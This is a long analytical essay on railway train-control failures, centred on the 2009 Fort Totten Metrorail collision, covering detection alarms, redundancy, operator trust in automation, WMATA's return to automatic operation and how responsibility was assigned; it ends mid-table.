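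Coverage is the hardest number to establish because engineers can work out which known failures a test reveals but cannot count the failures they have not thought of. Before 2009, nobody had tested Metrorail's modules for pulsed oscillation, so a coverage figure based on the known failures would have been too high. After the collision, WMATA planned six additional tests, including one for oscillation, one for the electrical signature of worn rail, and one for transmitters strong enough to make a neighbouring block read as clear.

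### How false alarms hide a real failure

An alarm can run continuously, so it may reveal a failure much sooner than a quarterly test. But few circuits fail, so even a small false-alarm rate among healthy circuits produces far more false alarms than real ones.

Suppose that five of 3,000 circuits have stopped detecting trains, close to the 4.8 in the example above. Assume also that in any week the alarm goes off for 95 percent of failing circuits and 5 percent of healthy ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a circuit with an alarm is really failing:

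P(failing | alarm) = P(alarm | failing) × P(failing) / P(alarm)

= (0.95 × 5/3,000) / (0.95 × 5/3,000 + 0.05 × 2,995/3,000) ≈ 0.03.

About 155 circuits set off an alarm that week, and fewer than five of them were failing. Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but then they miss more real failures. All the percentages in the first two columns below are assumptions.

| Failing circuits that set off an alarm | Healthy circuits that set off an alarm | False alarms a week | Failing circuits missed | Chance that an alarm is real |
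|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 5 percent | About 150 | 0.25 | 3 percent |
| 80 percent | 1 percent | About 30 | 1 | 12 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.1 percent | About 3 | 2.5 | 45 percent |

With the highest threshold, the system misses half of the failing circuits, and most alarms are still false.

Whether 3 percent is too low depends on who receives the alarm. A controller who has to decide within seconds whether to stop a line can do little with an alarm that is so rarely right. A maintenance department would have to test about 33 circuits to find one that is failing, which is a reasonable amount of work to prevent a collision like the one at Fort Totten, which killed nine people and, by the NTSB's estimate, did $12 million of damage to the trains. A weekly list for the maintenance crews would have been more useful than the brief messages on the controllers' screens.

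Combining evidence can work better than raising the threshold. For example, engineers could investigate only circuits that set off the alarm in two separate weeks. If false alarms occur at random, only about seven or eight healthy circuits would set it off twice, along with four or five failing ones, and the chance that a flagged circuit is failing would rise to about 38 percent. But this takes at least a week, and the Fort Totten circuit had been failing for only five days when the trains collided.

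About 100 circuits produced most of Metrorail's false alarms, so the same healthy circuits would have appeared on the list every week. Repairing those circuits would have removed most of the false alarms without changing the threshold. The NTSB supported WMATA's plan to develop a detection method with fewer false alarms before giving controllers real-time alerts.

### Backups that fail for the same reason

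Two devices are much safer than one if they fail independently. At time t after a test, the chance that both have failed is (λt)², and the average over the interval is λ²T²/3. With the figures used above and full test coverage, this average is about 2 in 100 million, roughly 6,000 times lower than for a single device.

A common-cause failure disables both devices at once. Engineers often use β for the share of failures that have a common cause, and Yokogawa's formula for two devices includes it. These failures add roughly βλT/2 to the chance that both devices have failed. If we assume β is 5 percent, that chance rises to about 6 in a million, and the second device makes the system only about 20 times safer. If every failure has a common cause, the second device doesn't make the system any safer.

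The controllers' screens at Fort Totten were close to that extreme. They relied on the same track circuits as the speed commands, so they could not confirm that a block was empty.

Two devices can fail from the same cause even if they don't share a sensor. On the Cambrian line, the server that handled speed restrictions had a standby in case the hardware failed. But if corrupted data caused the failure, as RAIB thinks probable, the standby gave no protection once it loaded the same data. Hong Kong's designers tried to avoid this weakness by not copying some of the data to their third computer, but then its safety depended on software rebuilding the missing data correctly.

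At Talerddig, the common cause was the slippery rail, which limited the emergency brake as much as the full service brake. The emergency sander was a better backup, but the driver had to operate it.

Testing alone is unlikely to find every common-cause failure in software, because there are too many combinations of conditions to try. RAIB says engineers normally also need to analyse what would happen if each part failed. For the Cambrian server, that would have meant working out what trains would receive, and what signallers would see, if one thread stopped. European standards already required designers to look for single failures like this, but RAIB could not establish why the hazard analysis had missed it.

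RAIB also points to defensive programming, which means writing software to handle invalid data safely. The server could have checked the restrictions for corruption before using them, or warned the signallers when it encountered an unexpected error. Either precaution could have made the signallers aware of the failure.

### Checks based on where a train has been

The NTSB suggested several backups for a train detection system, including a second set of track circuits, a system that tracks each train's location, and real-time monitoring for circuit failures. A second set of circuits would be expensive, and it could have the same fault if it used the same equipment racks. Tracking trains or monitoring circuits can use data that a railway already collects.

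Such a system can check whether a reading is plausible, given what came before. A train cannot vanish, so a block should change to "clear" only after the train has moved into a neighbouring block. At Fort Totten, this rule would have worked as follows:

1. Train 214 moves from block B2-312 into block B2-304, and both read as occupied.
2. The rear of the train leaves B2-312, which correctly changes to "clear".
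3. B2-304 also changes to "clear", but the next block, B2-301, has not become occupied.
4. The system has no evidence that the train has left B2-304, so it continues to treat the block as occupied and holds train 112 back.

Block B2-304 also read as clear sooner than train 214 could have left it. When the block first read as occupied, the front of the train was 29 feet short of it. To leave the block completely, the train had to cover those 29 feet, the 738 feet of the block and its own length of about 450 feet, or 1,217 feet in all. That would take more than 18 seconds at 45 mph, the highest speed the system allowed it. The block read as clear within 17 seconds, although the train was moving much more slowly than 45 mph.

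WMATA's central software already had a similar rule. If two occupied blocks changed to "clear" and the next one did not become occupied, the software issued an alarm for each. But WMATA classed these alarms as minor, and they had no effect on the speeds sent to trains.

The main drawback of using such a rule to stop trains is false stops. WMATA's software created and deleted more than 1,000 "ghost trains" a week, or about one every ten minutes. If each had kept a block marked as occupied until somebody confirmed it was empty, Metrorail could hardly have run a normal service. Even a filter that removed 99 percent of the ghosts would have left about ten false stops a week. Staff would then have had to authorise trains to enter blocks marked as occupied, and sooner or later one of those blocks might have had a train in it.

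A good filter would check how each train first appeared. WMATA's software created a train on the screen whenever two adjacent blocks read as occupied at once, so two neighbouring faulty circuits could produce a ghost. Both B2-304 and B2-312 were flickering on the morning of 17 June. A real train normally enters such a pair of blocks from the one before, so a pair that becomes occupied with no train next to it is probably a ghost. But a real train can also appear this way if it has just left a block that failed to detect it. WMATA's newer detection method ignores ghosts created by false occupancy readings and also covers junctions, which the original loss-of-shunt tool left out.

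A check of this kind can shorten the time a failure stays hidden, even if it never stops a train. The NTSB describes the loss-of-shunt tool as an extension of the quarterly shunt test, with real trains in place of the test wire. If engineers run the tool twice a day, T in the earlier example falls from three months to half a day. If the tool also reveals every loss of detection, the expected number of failing circuits drops from about 0.4 to 0.002.

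Plausibility checks can also protect stored data. On the Cambrian line, the control centre could have saved a count of the speed restrictions in memory where a restart would not erase it, then kept trains from running if the number afterwards was different. In Hong Kong, the backup computer could have compared its list of conflict zones with the fixed track layout before taking control. A station with a crossover but no conflict zone should have failed that comparison. These checks would probably cause fewer false stops than checks on moving trains, because track layouts and long-standing speed restrictions rarely change.

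### What a second, independent sensor costs

A railway can also compare two sensors that work in different ways, such as a track circuit and an axle counter. For safety, it would treat a block as occupied if either sensor registered a train. Suppose each sensor misses a train once in 10,000 cases and reports a nonexistent one once in 1,000. If the sensors fail independently, together they miss a train once in 100 million cases, but they report a nonexistent one about twice as often as a single sensor.

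A third sensor allows a majority vote. Under the same assumptions, the system misses a train in about three cases in 100 million and reports a false one in about three in a million. It misses slightly more trains than the pair but causes far fewer false stops. Both figures assume that the sensors fail independently. If all three share a power supply, or take a train's length from the same faulty database, they can all give the same wrong answer.

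Singapore already had two different ways of detecting trains on the line east of Pioneer. Holding trains there whenever the two disagreed would have delayed passengers, sometimes because of a false alarm. This check was not possible beyond Pioneer, where there was no second system to compare with CBTC.

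## What a person supervising a reliable system can be expected to notice

On most trains, the driver's eyesight provides a check that is independent of the signalling. If automatic detection fails, the driver may still see the train ahead and brake. At Fort Totten in 2009, the operator of train 112 pressed the emergency brake button, but too late to prevent the collision. Near Rosslyn in 2005, two operators in a similar position stopped in time.

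### What the operator of train 112 could see

On 18 July 2009, the NTSB put a train where train 214 had stopped and had a second train approach it from behind, at the same time of day and in similar weather. The track curves there, and a fence beside it blocks part of the view. Part of the stopped train came into view from the second train's cab at about 1,180 feet. Its whole rear, with both red marker lights, came into view only at 470 feet.

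The NTSB then calculated what emergency braking would have achieved. If the operator had braked the moment she had a full view, her train would still have hit the other at about 24 mph. If she had braked three seconds later, it would have hit at about 44 mph. Both results are consistent with a train running at about 56 mph (82.4 feet per second) and slowing by 5.9 feet per second every second. Such a train stops in

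d = v²/2a = 82.4²/(2 × 5.9) ≈ 575 feet.

The first two rows of the table follow from that estimate, and the last two are the NTSB's own results.

| When the operator brakes | Distance to train 214 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At the first partial view | 1,180 feet | Stops about 600 feet short |
| About seven seconds later | 575 feet | Just stops in time |
| At the first full view | 470 feet | Hits at 24 mph |
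| Three seconds after the full view | About 220 feet | Hits at 44 mph |

The NTSB could not determine how quickly the operator reacted. Its main estimate is that the trains collided at 49 mph. If so, the same figures suggest that she braked about four seconds after the other train came into full view.

The agency correctly concluded that the operator did not have enough time to stop once train 214 was in full view. But she could have seen part of a train for nearly nine seconds before then, and braking in the first seven would have prevented the collision. A full explanation of the accident must therefore also cover why a glimpse of a train ahead was no reason to brake.

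The NTSB attributes the operator's failure to react sooner to her trust in the automatic system. She had been driving trains for only a few months, but she regularly worked the Red Line in the rush hour, when the system often stopped one train behind another. When it stopped her train that afternoon, a passenger heard her announce that there was a train ahead. She could not have seen one from there, so she was probably relying on experience. When her train started again, she would have assumed that the train ahead had moved on. Even after seeing it, she had to realise both that it was standing still and that her own train was not going to brake.

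The operator of train 214 made a similar assumption. On a busy line, the failure looked like ordinary traffic, so when his permitted speed fell to zero in the faulty block, he attributed it to the train ahead.

The Rosslyn operators stopped about 50 and 20 feet short. The most likely difference is in speed and sight lines, since an operator who is moving slowly or can see a long way has more time to notice that the train isn't slowing. Their margins were still thin. At 30 mph, a train covers 50 feet in just over a second and 20 feet in less than half a second, so if they were going that fast, a slightly slower reaction would have caused a collision there too.

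### Whether "complacency" is the right word

To support its argument about trust, the NTSB cited an experiment reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people took part in four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They handled tracking and fuel management by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, either high or low. For the others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

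After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using automation whose reliability kept changing. But when monitoring was the only task, everyone monitored very well, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

The second result makes the experiment an imperfect match for a train cab. An operator in automatic mode has few other tasks, so one might expect her to monitor well. But the malfunctions in the experiment had to be frequent enough to measure within half an hour, whereas a train operator can work for years without a detection failure. The study supports the NTSB's general point about trust better than it supports predictions about how a particular operator will perform on a given day.

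An earlier experiment, published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1989, found no such effect. People monitored simulated air traffic with a computer aid that looked for possible conflicts between aircraft. The researchers compared how well people noticed the same conflicts when the aid missed them and when they had no aid. They expected the aid to make people less alert and less efficient, but the results did not support this.

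There is also an objection to the word "complacency", which implies that the person ought to have looked more often. Looking has a cost, because it takes attention from other work. Suppose that each look costs c, that failures occur λ times an hour, and that an unnoticed failure does harm at a rate of h an hour. Someone who looks every T hours bears an average hourly cost of

c/T + λhT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2c/λh). If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between looks becomes ten times longer. On this reasoning, a person who checks a reliable system less often may simply be dividing attention sensibly.

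*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a more detailed test of this idea, using data from an earlier flight simulation. In its model, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was, which does not fit the simple formula. People with constant, highly reliable automation departed from that pattern and so monitored less efficiently, but they moved closer to it over time. If growing trust had been making them careless, they should have moved further away, so complacency is a doubtful explanation for their poor monitoring.

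For railways, the dispute over the word matters less than the time available to react. The formula assumes that harm builds up gradually, but at Fort Totten the operator had about seven seconds. To be sure of using them, she would have had to check the track every few seconds, each time ready to disbelieve the speed command. Checking every five seconds would mean about 5,000 checks in a seven-hour shift, for a failure most operators never encounter.

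Telling people to be more careful, as SMRT did after the Joo Koon collision, is unlikely to achieve this. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, found complacency in both experts and beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias, the related tendency to follow a faulty decision aid, persists despite training and instructions and affects teams as well as individuals. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, changing the automation's reliability over time helped. A railway cannot make its train protection less reliable to keep drivers alert, but it can simulate failures in training.

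### Train drivers under automatic operation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including taking over when the equipment fails. These tasks are often the hardest, and the automation has removed the routine work that would have kept people in practice for them. Between failures, people also have to watch the equipment reliably for long periods. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues, 2026) applies this part of her argument to modern train drivers.

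At grade of automation 2 (GoA2), the train accelerates and brakes by itself while a driver stays in the cab to work the doors, supervise and deal with the unexpected. Several European railways plan to introduce it on main lines. In *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) compared drivers' tasks with and without GoA2 on a Swedish line. They expect drivers using it to become more bored and tired, and to lose skill gradually. They identified these risks through a desk analysis and did not measure them. In a Dutch simulation for the same project, the extra work fell on the controllers, because the information from the automatic trains did not match their existing software and procedures.

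There is some direct evidence that drivers react more slowly when the train controls its own speed than when they control it themselves. Brandenburger and Jipp (2017) found this in *Effects of Expertise for Automatic Train Operations*, which tested 26 train drivers in a realistic simulator with critical events outside the normal routine. The results on whether experience helped were inconclusive.

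Drivers need time to react to an obstacle as well as to see it. Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating train drivers’ performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*, had 43 drivers sound the horn whenever they noticed a cube, which appeared 800 metres ahead on or beside the track. Average reaction times ranged from just over one second, for a large, bright cube at 160 km/h, to nearly 16 seconds, for a small, dull one at 40 km/h. At 100 km/h and above, drivers took between 1.1 and 1.6 seconds to react to the cubes that looked largest on the screen.

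A stopped train is larger still, but these drivers were driving manually, knew that cubes would appear and did not have to decide whether one was dangerous. The Fort Totten operator had to notice the train, realise that it was not moving, stop expecting the system to brake and then reach for the button, so the four seconds estimated for her do not seem slow by comparison.

Experiments with cars show that physically taking back control adds to the delay. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* tested 32 drivers in a simulator. They first had to get their hands back on the wheel, which lengthened their steering reaction times to between 1.2 and 1.7 seconds. When the automation reached its limit in a bend, none of them stayed in their lane. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that, in a simulated night-time and daytime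 drive, most people responded early to hazards when they were driving and waited longer when they were supervising. A train driver doesn't have to steer, so the delays will differ, but a train at 56 mph travels 82 feet in every extra second.

The evidence on fatigue is mixed. According to Bosch and colleagues, an earlier simulator study found that train drivers under GoA2 had less work but reported more fatigue than staff who supervised more highly automated trains. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, which studied cars on real roads, suggests that automation's effect on fatigue may be smaller than some earlier research indicated. It notes that people also get tired when they drive manually, so a video of someone asleep in a self-driving car does not prove that the automation caused them to fall asleep.

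Railways have long used dead-man pedals, and buttons that drivers must press at intervals, to check that drivers are alert. These devices detect a driver who has collapsed, but Bosch and colleagues report that drivers learn to respond out of habit while their attention is elsewhere. In their own experiment, they used several kinds of sensor to monitor 14 drivers in a simulator and six on a real train, before and after an hour-long memory task meant to tire them. Heart rate variability and breathing changed as expected, but brain activity, blinking and the drivers' behaviour showed no clear pattern. The method is not yet a practical alarm, because the experiment included so few drivers and vibration disrupted the equipment on the real train. Even a reliable alarm would detect only tiredness, and an alert driver can still believe a false speed command.

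Researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, have listed compulsory periods of manual driving as a possible countermeasure. Washington tried something far more drastic.

### Washington's fifteen years of manual driving

After the collision at Fort Totten, WMATA switched all of Metrorail to manual driving. It did not restore automatic train operation (ATO) until 15 December 2024, and then only on the Red Line.

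Switching to manual driving made sense as an immediate precaution, because nobody yet knew what had failed. But it did little to remedy the fault, because automatic train protection (ATP) sends a driver in manual mode the same false speed command. Manual driving can still help, since a driver who controls the speed may slow down at the first glimpse of a train without having to overrule the automation. The daily search for lost trains and the removal of the old modules dealt with the fault much more directly.

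Manual driving also had risks. The Washington Times (2016) reported that federal officials were investigating more than 50 cases since 2012 in which Metrorail trains had passed stop signals. In July 2016, an operator ran a red signal at Glenmont and nearly hit two workers who were trying to stop him. None of these cases had caused a serious accident, but the Federal Transit Administration called the problem "pervasive and serious".

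The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC) reviewed WMATA's safety certification before trains could carry passengers in automatic mode again, and agreed to its use on the Red Line on 9 December 2024. WMATA still planned to use manual driving in some situations. WMSC's *Red Signal Overruns presented at December 10 2024 Meeting* (2024) lists situations in which manual driving would remain the safest mode, including rail yards, single-track working, track with work crews on it, and slippery rails in snow, ice or the leaf season.

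The main problem after the restart was trains stopping in the wrong place. On the first day, some went past their stopping point, by as little as a foot, according to Trains' *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns*. WMATA introduced countermeasures on 31 December because overruns were increasing, and inspectors visited an operators' class unannounced in February to check them, according to WMSC's *ATO Training Inspection* (2025). The commission then refused to let WMATA extend ATO to other lines after 217 overruns since December, according to Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system*. Its conditions, listed in WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun Events Presented at May 13 2025 Public Meeting* (2025), included a formal process for reviewing each overrun.

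WMATA's general manager, Randy Clarke, insisted that overruns were a matter of reliability, not safety. WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025) quotes his figures of 30 overruns on the Red Line in April 2025 and 99.99 percent reliability, which together imply roughly 300,000 station stops. He has a point, because ATP still keeps trains apart when one stops a few feet too far along a platform. The WMSC also had good reason to press him, because an operator who regularly has to correct an automatic system is not supervising a reliable one.

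Overruns became less frequent. The Red Line had 40 in its first ten days of ATO, or four a day on average, but only one a day in April. The Green and Yellow lines, which followed in May, had 25 in their first ten days, according to WTOP's *Metro’s early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025). A WMSC engineer credited lessons from the Red Line for the improvement. The remaining lines returned to automatic operation in June 2025, which METRO Magazine described as the first full return since 2009.

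In Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*, WMATA reported that no train in automatic mode had passed a red signal since December. That is encouraging but weak evidence. Trains passed red signals fifty times between 2012 and August 2016, or about 11 times a year across the whole railway. If a quarter of those cases were on the Red Line, manual driving at that rate would have produced one or two in six months, with about a one-in-four chance of none.

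The comparison also leaves out places where trains run without ATO. A train passed a red signal at Mount Vernon Square in July 2023, and WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun at Mount Vernon Sq. Station* (2024) concludes that ATO would not have prevented it. Another train passed a red signal in Brentwood Rail Yard on 15 September 2025, three months after the full return to ATO. WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun at Brentwood Rail Yard* (2026) links this to an existing finding that Metrorail assigns staff to lines and yards without first training them on the layout. WMATA is due to correct this by June 2027. The movements still driven manually are often the awkward ones, as Bainbridge's argument would predict, and operators who drive automatically for most of the day will get less practice at them.

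### The accidents that protection prevents

Metrorail trains ran under ATP whether they were driven manually or automatically, so we can use Washington's experience to compare the two ways of driving, but not to learn what would happen without ATP. Accident reports are also a poor guide to that question, because investigators seldom write about trains that stopped where they should.

Some indirect evidence comes from how often drivers make the mistakes that protection is meant to catch. Short gives counts of about 200 potentially dangerous passes of red signals a year in Britain and just under 500 signalling wrong-side failures a year across Europe. The counts come from different periods and miss unreported cases. Even so, British drivers made this one type of error nearly half as often as signalling across Europe had wrong-side failures of any type. At Elstow, the braking calculation suggests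 that an automatic stop at the red signal would have prevented the collision.

Protection also acts far more often than one would guess from accident statistics. On the other train in the Talerddig collision, ETCS had applied the brakes 17 times in 21 days. Most of those interventions probably prevented at most a few seconds of excess speed, and some may have resulted from the hidden warnings RAIB criticised. To find out how many prevented an accident, a railway would have to work out where each train would have stopped without the intervention.

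## How blame was divided between equipment, suppliers and staff

The NTSB's statement of probable cause for the Fort Totten collision named two causes. The track circuit modules failed, so the control system stopped detecting train 214 and sent train 112 towards it. WMATA had also failed to ensure that crews everywhere used the improved shunt test developed after Rosslyn, which would have exposed the faulty circuit. The statement does not mention any employee, including the operator of train 112, who died in the collision. The NTSB thought she had not braked sooner because she trusted the automatic system.

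The agency added six contributing factors. Two concern outside bodies: the Tri-State Oversight Committee, which supervised Metrorail's safety for Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia, and the Federal Transit Administration (FTA), which distributes federal money for public transport.

| Contributing factor | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|
| WMATA lacked a safety culture | In five years, the chief safety officer had reported to four different posts |
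| WMATA did not maintain and monitor its train control effectively | The loss-of-shunt tool had fallen into disuse |
| GRS/Alstom provided no maintenance plan that would detect stray signals | A technician who followed the manufacturer's procedures would have missed the fault |
| WMATA's board oversaw safety ineffectively | Directors did not seek adequate information about corrective plans left open after audits |
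| The Tri-State Oversight Committee was ineffective and lacked authority | Its staff needed WMATA's permission to enter the railway, and 48 corrective plans were still open in early 2010, some from 2004 |
| The FTA had no legal authority to oversee safety | It could withhold up to 5 percent of some funds, but from the state or urban area and not from the railway |

Five of the six factors concern organisations that ran or supervised the railway. The NTSB did not weight the factors, so we can't tell from its statement whether the manufacturer or WMATA was more at fault.

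The NTSB considered why so many people died separately from what caused the collision. All the deaths were in the leading car of train 112, one of Metrorail's oldest type. In 2004 a car of the same type had lost about 34 feet of its interior in a collision at an estimated 36 mph. The NTSB then asked WMATA to retire these cars early or strengthen them. WMATA replied that strengthening them was not feasible and that tax leases obliged it to keep them in service until at least the end of 2014. The leases therefore help explain the number of deaths, although they did not cause the collision.

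### How the NTSB treated the staff

The NTSB concluded that nobody could have expected the controllers to know that a collision was imminent or to warn either operator. According to *In the Matter of the Fort Totten Metrorail Cases*, a 2012 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in the later lawsuits, the software issued 17 failed-vacant alarms for the stretch between Takoma and Fort Totten in the hour before the collision. That was almost as many as the whole railway averaged in an hour, which was about 18, or 3,000 a week. The number is better evidence against the design of the alarm system than against the people on duty, because WMATA had no protocol for responding to these alarms.

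The operator of train 214, which was hit, had broken a rule by driving manually, as he had many times before. He argued that operators "have the ultimate and final responsibility" for their passengers' safety. The NTSB rejected this defence because such provisions are meant for unusual situations in which following a rule would create a risk.

The operator's low speed helps explain why the train stopped wholly inside the faulty block. In that sense he was one of the causes of the collision, but the NTSB did not include him in the probable cause or the contributing factors. That seems right, because the circuit was failing to detect trains whether they were driven manually or automatically, and he had no reason to suspect the block was dangerous.

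The operator preferred manual driving because he did not trust the automatic system to stop the train correctly at platforms. WMATA treated a badly placed stop as a personnel problem, and he kept driving manually even after managers had counselled him. The NTSB inferred that his safety concerns and the threat of discipline for a bad stop outweighed the threat of discipline for breaking the rule by driving manually. The control centre's screens showed each train's driving mode, but WMATA never treated manual driving as a sign that operators distrusted the equipment. Trains overran platforms after automatic operation returned in 2024, which makes his concern look more reasonable.

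The agency came closest to faulting individuals in its findings on the maintenance crews. It found that the crews would have discovered the failure, and could have prevented the accident, if they had placed their shunts as WMATA's procedures required. But it held WMATA responsible for not ensuring that technicians received, understood and followed its bulletins.

### Supplier and operator in Singapore and Hong Kong

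After the Joo Koon collision, Thales executive Millar Crawford apologised to the injured, and the company accepted full responsibility. The transport minister, Khaw Boon Wan, said that "Thales could have done better", as Torque reported. He also acknowledged that, in hindsight, the plan to run the new extension as a seamless part of the old line had brought "a lot of complications".

In a written reply, the Singapore Ministry of Transport said the failure conditions resulted from running two signalling systems on one line. Thales was responsible for software that could not handle those conditions, but the decision to open the line with both systems was not a software error. LTA published only a summary of its investigation, so outsiders cannot judge how carefully anyone assessed the risk beforehand.

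LTA does penalise the operator, SMRT, when it considers SMRT responsible. LTA (2025) announced a S$3 million penalty after a train's axle box failed in 2024, damaging the track and closing part of the same line for six days. Its decision to attribute the Joo Koon collision to the signalling software therefore does not simply reflect a habit of sparing the operator.

In Hong Kong, MTR blamed Thales for three errors in carrying out a software change in 2017, according to Tsang in *MTR Corp blames Thales for crash*. The regulator, EMSD, agreed that a programming error had caused the collision, and criticised the contractor for an incomplete risk assessment and for not simulating as much as possible before the track tests. But it also told MTR to avoid "over-reliance on the contractor" and to be extra vigilant, because the project was important and its design non-standard.

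The criticism of MTR was mild. EMSD described the third computer as the contractor's own unusual design, although MTR had specified a third computer in the contract. The contractor made the coding error, but MTR went ahead with the drill after warnings from its safety assessor.

### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator nearest to a failed automated system to a car's crumple zone. A crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the operator takes the moral and legal blame for the failure, which protects the system's reputation. This can happen deliberately or by accident, and it is unfair because the operator had only limited control.

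One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that the automatic system had started. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing the accident primarily to human error. A presidential commission later identified systemic problems, but it too wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

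The official findings attributed the Fort Totten, Joo Koon and Hong Kong collisions mainly to equipment, software or organisations. On the Cambrian line, RAIB reminded drivers to report missing speed restrictions but addressed its recommendations to Network Rail and Hitachi.

These cases were selected for their equipment failures, so they can't be used to judge how often operators are blamed. They do show that an inquiry can avoid blaming the nearest person. This is partly because the NTSB looks for changes that would prevent another accident and does not decide liability. Staff were also represented in the Fort Totten investigation, because the transit workers' union was a party to it alongside WMATA and the suppliers. Investigators also found that the block still read as clear while both wrecked trains stood on it. If the fault had disappeared, as it did at Rosslyn, the operator, who had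 braked too late and died in the crash, might have seemed much more likely to be at fault.

Elish also discusses news coverage and public opinion, which form long before an inquiry reports. At Urda, the transport minister called the controller's order "erroneous" on the day of the collision. In Singapore, LTA identified a software problem on the evening of the collision there, as Malay Mail (2017) reported, and LTA's later investigation confirmed this. Early official statements can therefore be right, and officials do not always blame the person closest to the accident. In both countries, though, officials first blamed something other than the government's own decisions.

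Prosecutions fit her argument better. In 2018 an automated Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes that prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to identify the victim. A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant committed an offence. It can't convict equipment, and it has no duty to find out what would make the next accident less likely.

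### What the lawsuits decided

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) offers another reason why operators take the blame: the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue. After Fort Totten, the families instead sued WMATA and three companies: Alstom, Ansaldo (formerly US&S, which made the new bonds) and ARINC, which had developed the control centre's software.

In February 2012, all four accepted liability to avoid "significant risks and costs", according to UPI (2012). IEEE Spectrum's *2009 DC Metro Fatal Crash* describes this as WMATA's first public admission of responsibility. By then WMATA had settled seven of the nine death cases, and a lawyer for the families said the parties could concentrate on fair compensation instead of fault (CBS News' *Metro Settles Most Death Suits From D.C. Train Crash* (2012)). Claims Journal (2013) reported that WMATA fought to keep the settlements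 secret until a judge ordered their release. The NTSB, by contrast, had published its evidence and reasoning in 2010.

The legal argument over causes continued after the admission. The three companies argued that WMATA's negligence was a "superseding cause", meaning a later wrong that breaks the causal chain between an earlier wrong and the harm. They said that WMATA had left a circuit in service that it knew was malfunctioning, and that the circuit was still bobbing after crews had visited it on three later days. WMATA replied that it had regarded bobbing as a maintenance problem, not a danger. In September 2012, Judge Reggie Walton refused to dismiss the claims on this ground. He held that a jury could reasonably find that the companies should have foreseen that WMATA would fail to act on a work order for five days.

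Ansaldo argued that its bonds had not caused the collision, which was also the NTSB's view. But an expert witness for Alstom testified that the new bond's lower impedance (its resistance to an alternating current) drew more current from the module and made the transistors more likely to oscillate. With the figures for this block, 132.6 ohms against 140.6, the current at the same voltage rises by

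140.6/132.6 − 1 ≈ 6 percent.

This change is small compared with the increase in the power setting from 30 to 55 percent. Both views may be partly right. The modules oscillated without Ansaldo's bonds, but a higher current could have made the pulses stronger. Walton left the question to a jury.

The contracts provided another argument against Ansaldo. The company was originally going to replace the bonds and modules together, but WMATA split the work because of safety concerns about outside staff on the tracks. As a result, new bonds were temporarily used with old modules. The later contract required Ansaldo to supply bonds compatible with the old modules and to analyse the hazards. WMATA alleged that Ansaldo had done nothing to check whether the combination was safe.

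Some rulings had little to do with who could have prevented the collision. WMATA shares the legal immunity of the governments that created it, except for contracts and certain kinds of negligence. When the companies asked the court to make WMATA bear their losses on grounds of fairness, Judge Walton dismissed the request because WMATA had not waived its immunity from such claims. Alstom also had a defence against part of WMATA's claim because of a ten-year limit on claims over old installations.

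Immunity also covered WMATA's decision to class the track circuit alarms as minor. Judge Walton said the court could not "second-guess" the decision, according to Courthouse News' *Judge Pares Claims from D.C. Metro Crash Lawsuit*. The NTSB had criticised the same alarm system and cited its design in explaining why the controllers were not to blame.

### The case for holding individuals to account

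*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives a formal argument for leniency towards operators. If the best policy is always to follow an automatic indication, and a strict procedure requires it, the operator only converts the indication into an action and has zero causal responsibility in the paper's model. This argument fits the Cambrian signallers quite well, since they saw green flags and followed the procedure, but it fits badly for the Rosslyn operators, who prevented two collisions by overruling the automatic system.

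An operator can also deserve blame. The NTSB criticised WMATA for enforcing its rules inconsistently, but it did not accept that operators could ignore a rule whenever they thought best. It recommended confidential reporting without punishment, but the federal pilot scheme it cited as an example does not protect intentional misconduct. Without that exception, staff could escape discipline for deliberately dangerous acts by reporting them.

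Another risk is that nobody may answer for a failure. *Unsafe at any AUC* lists the diffusion of accountability through complex systems alongside blaming operators. After Fort Totten, the NTSB described management failures by department or office, and the court could not examine WMATA's choice of alarm settings. The families received compensation, but neither the investigation nor the court case required a particular manager to explain why the loss-of-shunt tool was no longer used.

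*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* suggests looking at what someone's role required and whether it demanded too much. A fair judgment would also consider whether the person knew of the danger and had the time and authority to act. By these standards, the case against the controllers is weak, and the case against the managers who received the tool is stronger, because engineers had told them to use it every month and they did not have to decide within seconds. Holding individuals accountable therefore need not mean blaming the person closest to the accident.

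Punishing staff makes accidents harder to investigate if it stops people from talking. The operator of train 214 chose a driving mode partly to avoid discipline, and at Urda the controller, who faced a criminal inquiry, declined to speak even to the accident investigators. If punishment is necessary, a separate body should decide on it, so that witnesses have less reason to hide what happened from investigators.

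### What each kind of attribution changed

| Who assigned responsibility | To what or whom | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB | The GRS modules | A programme to remove them |
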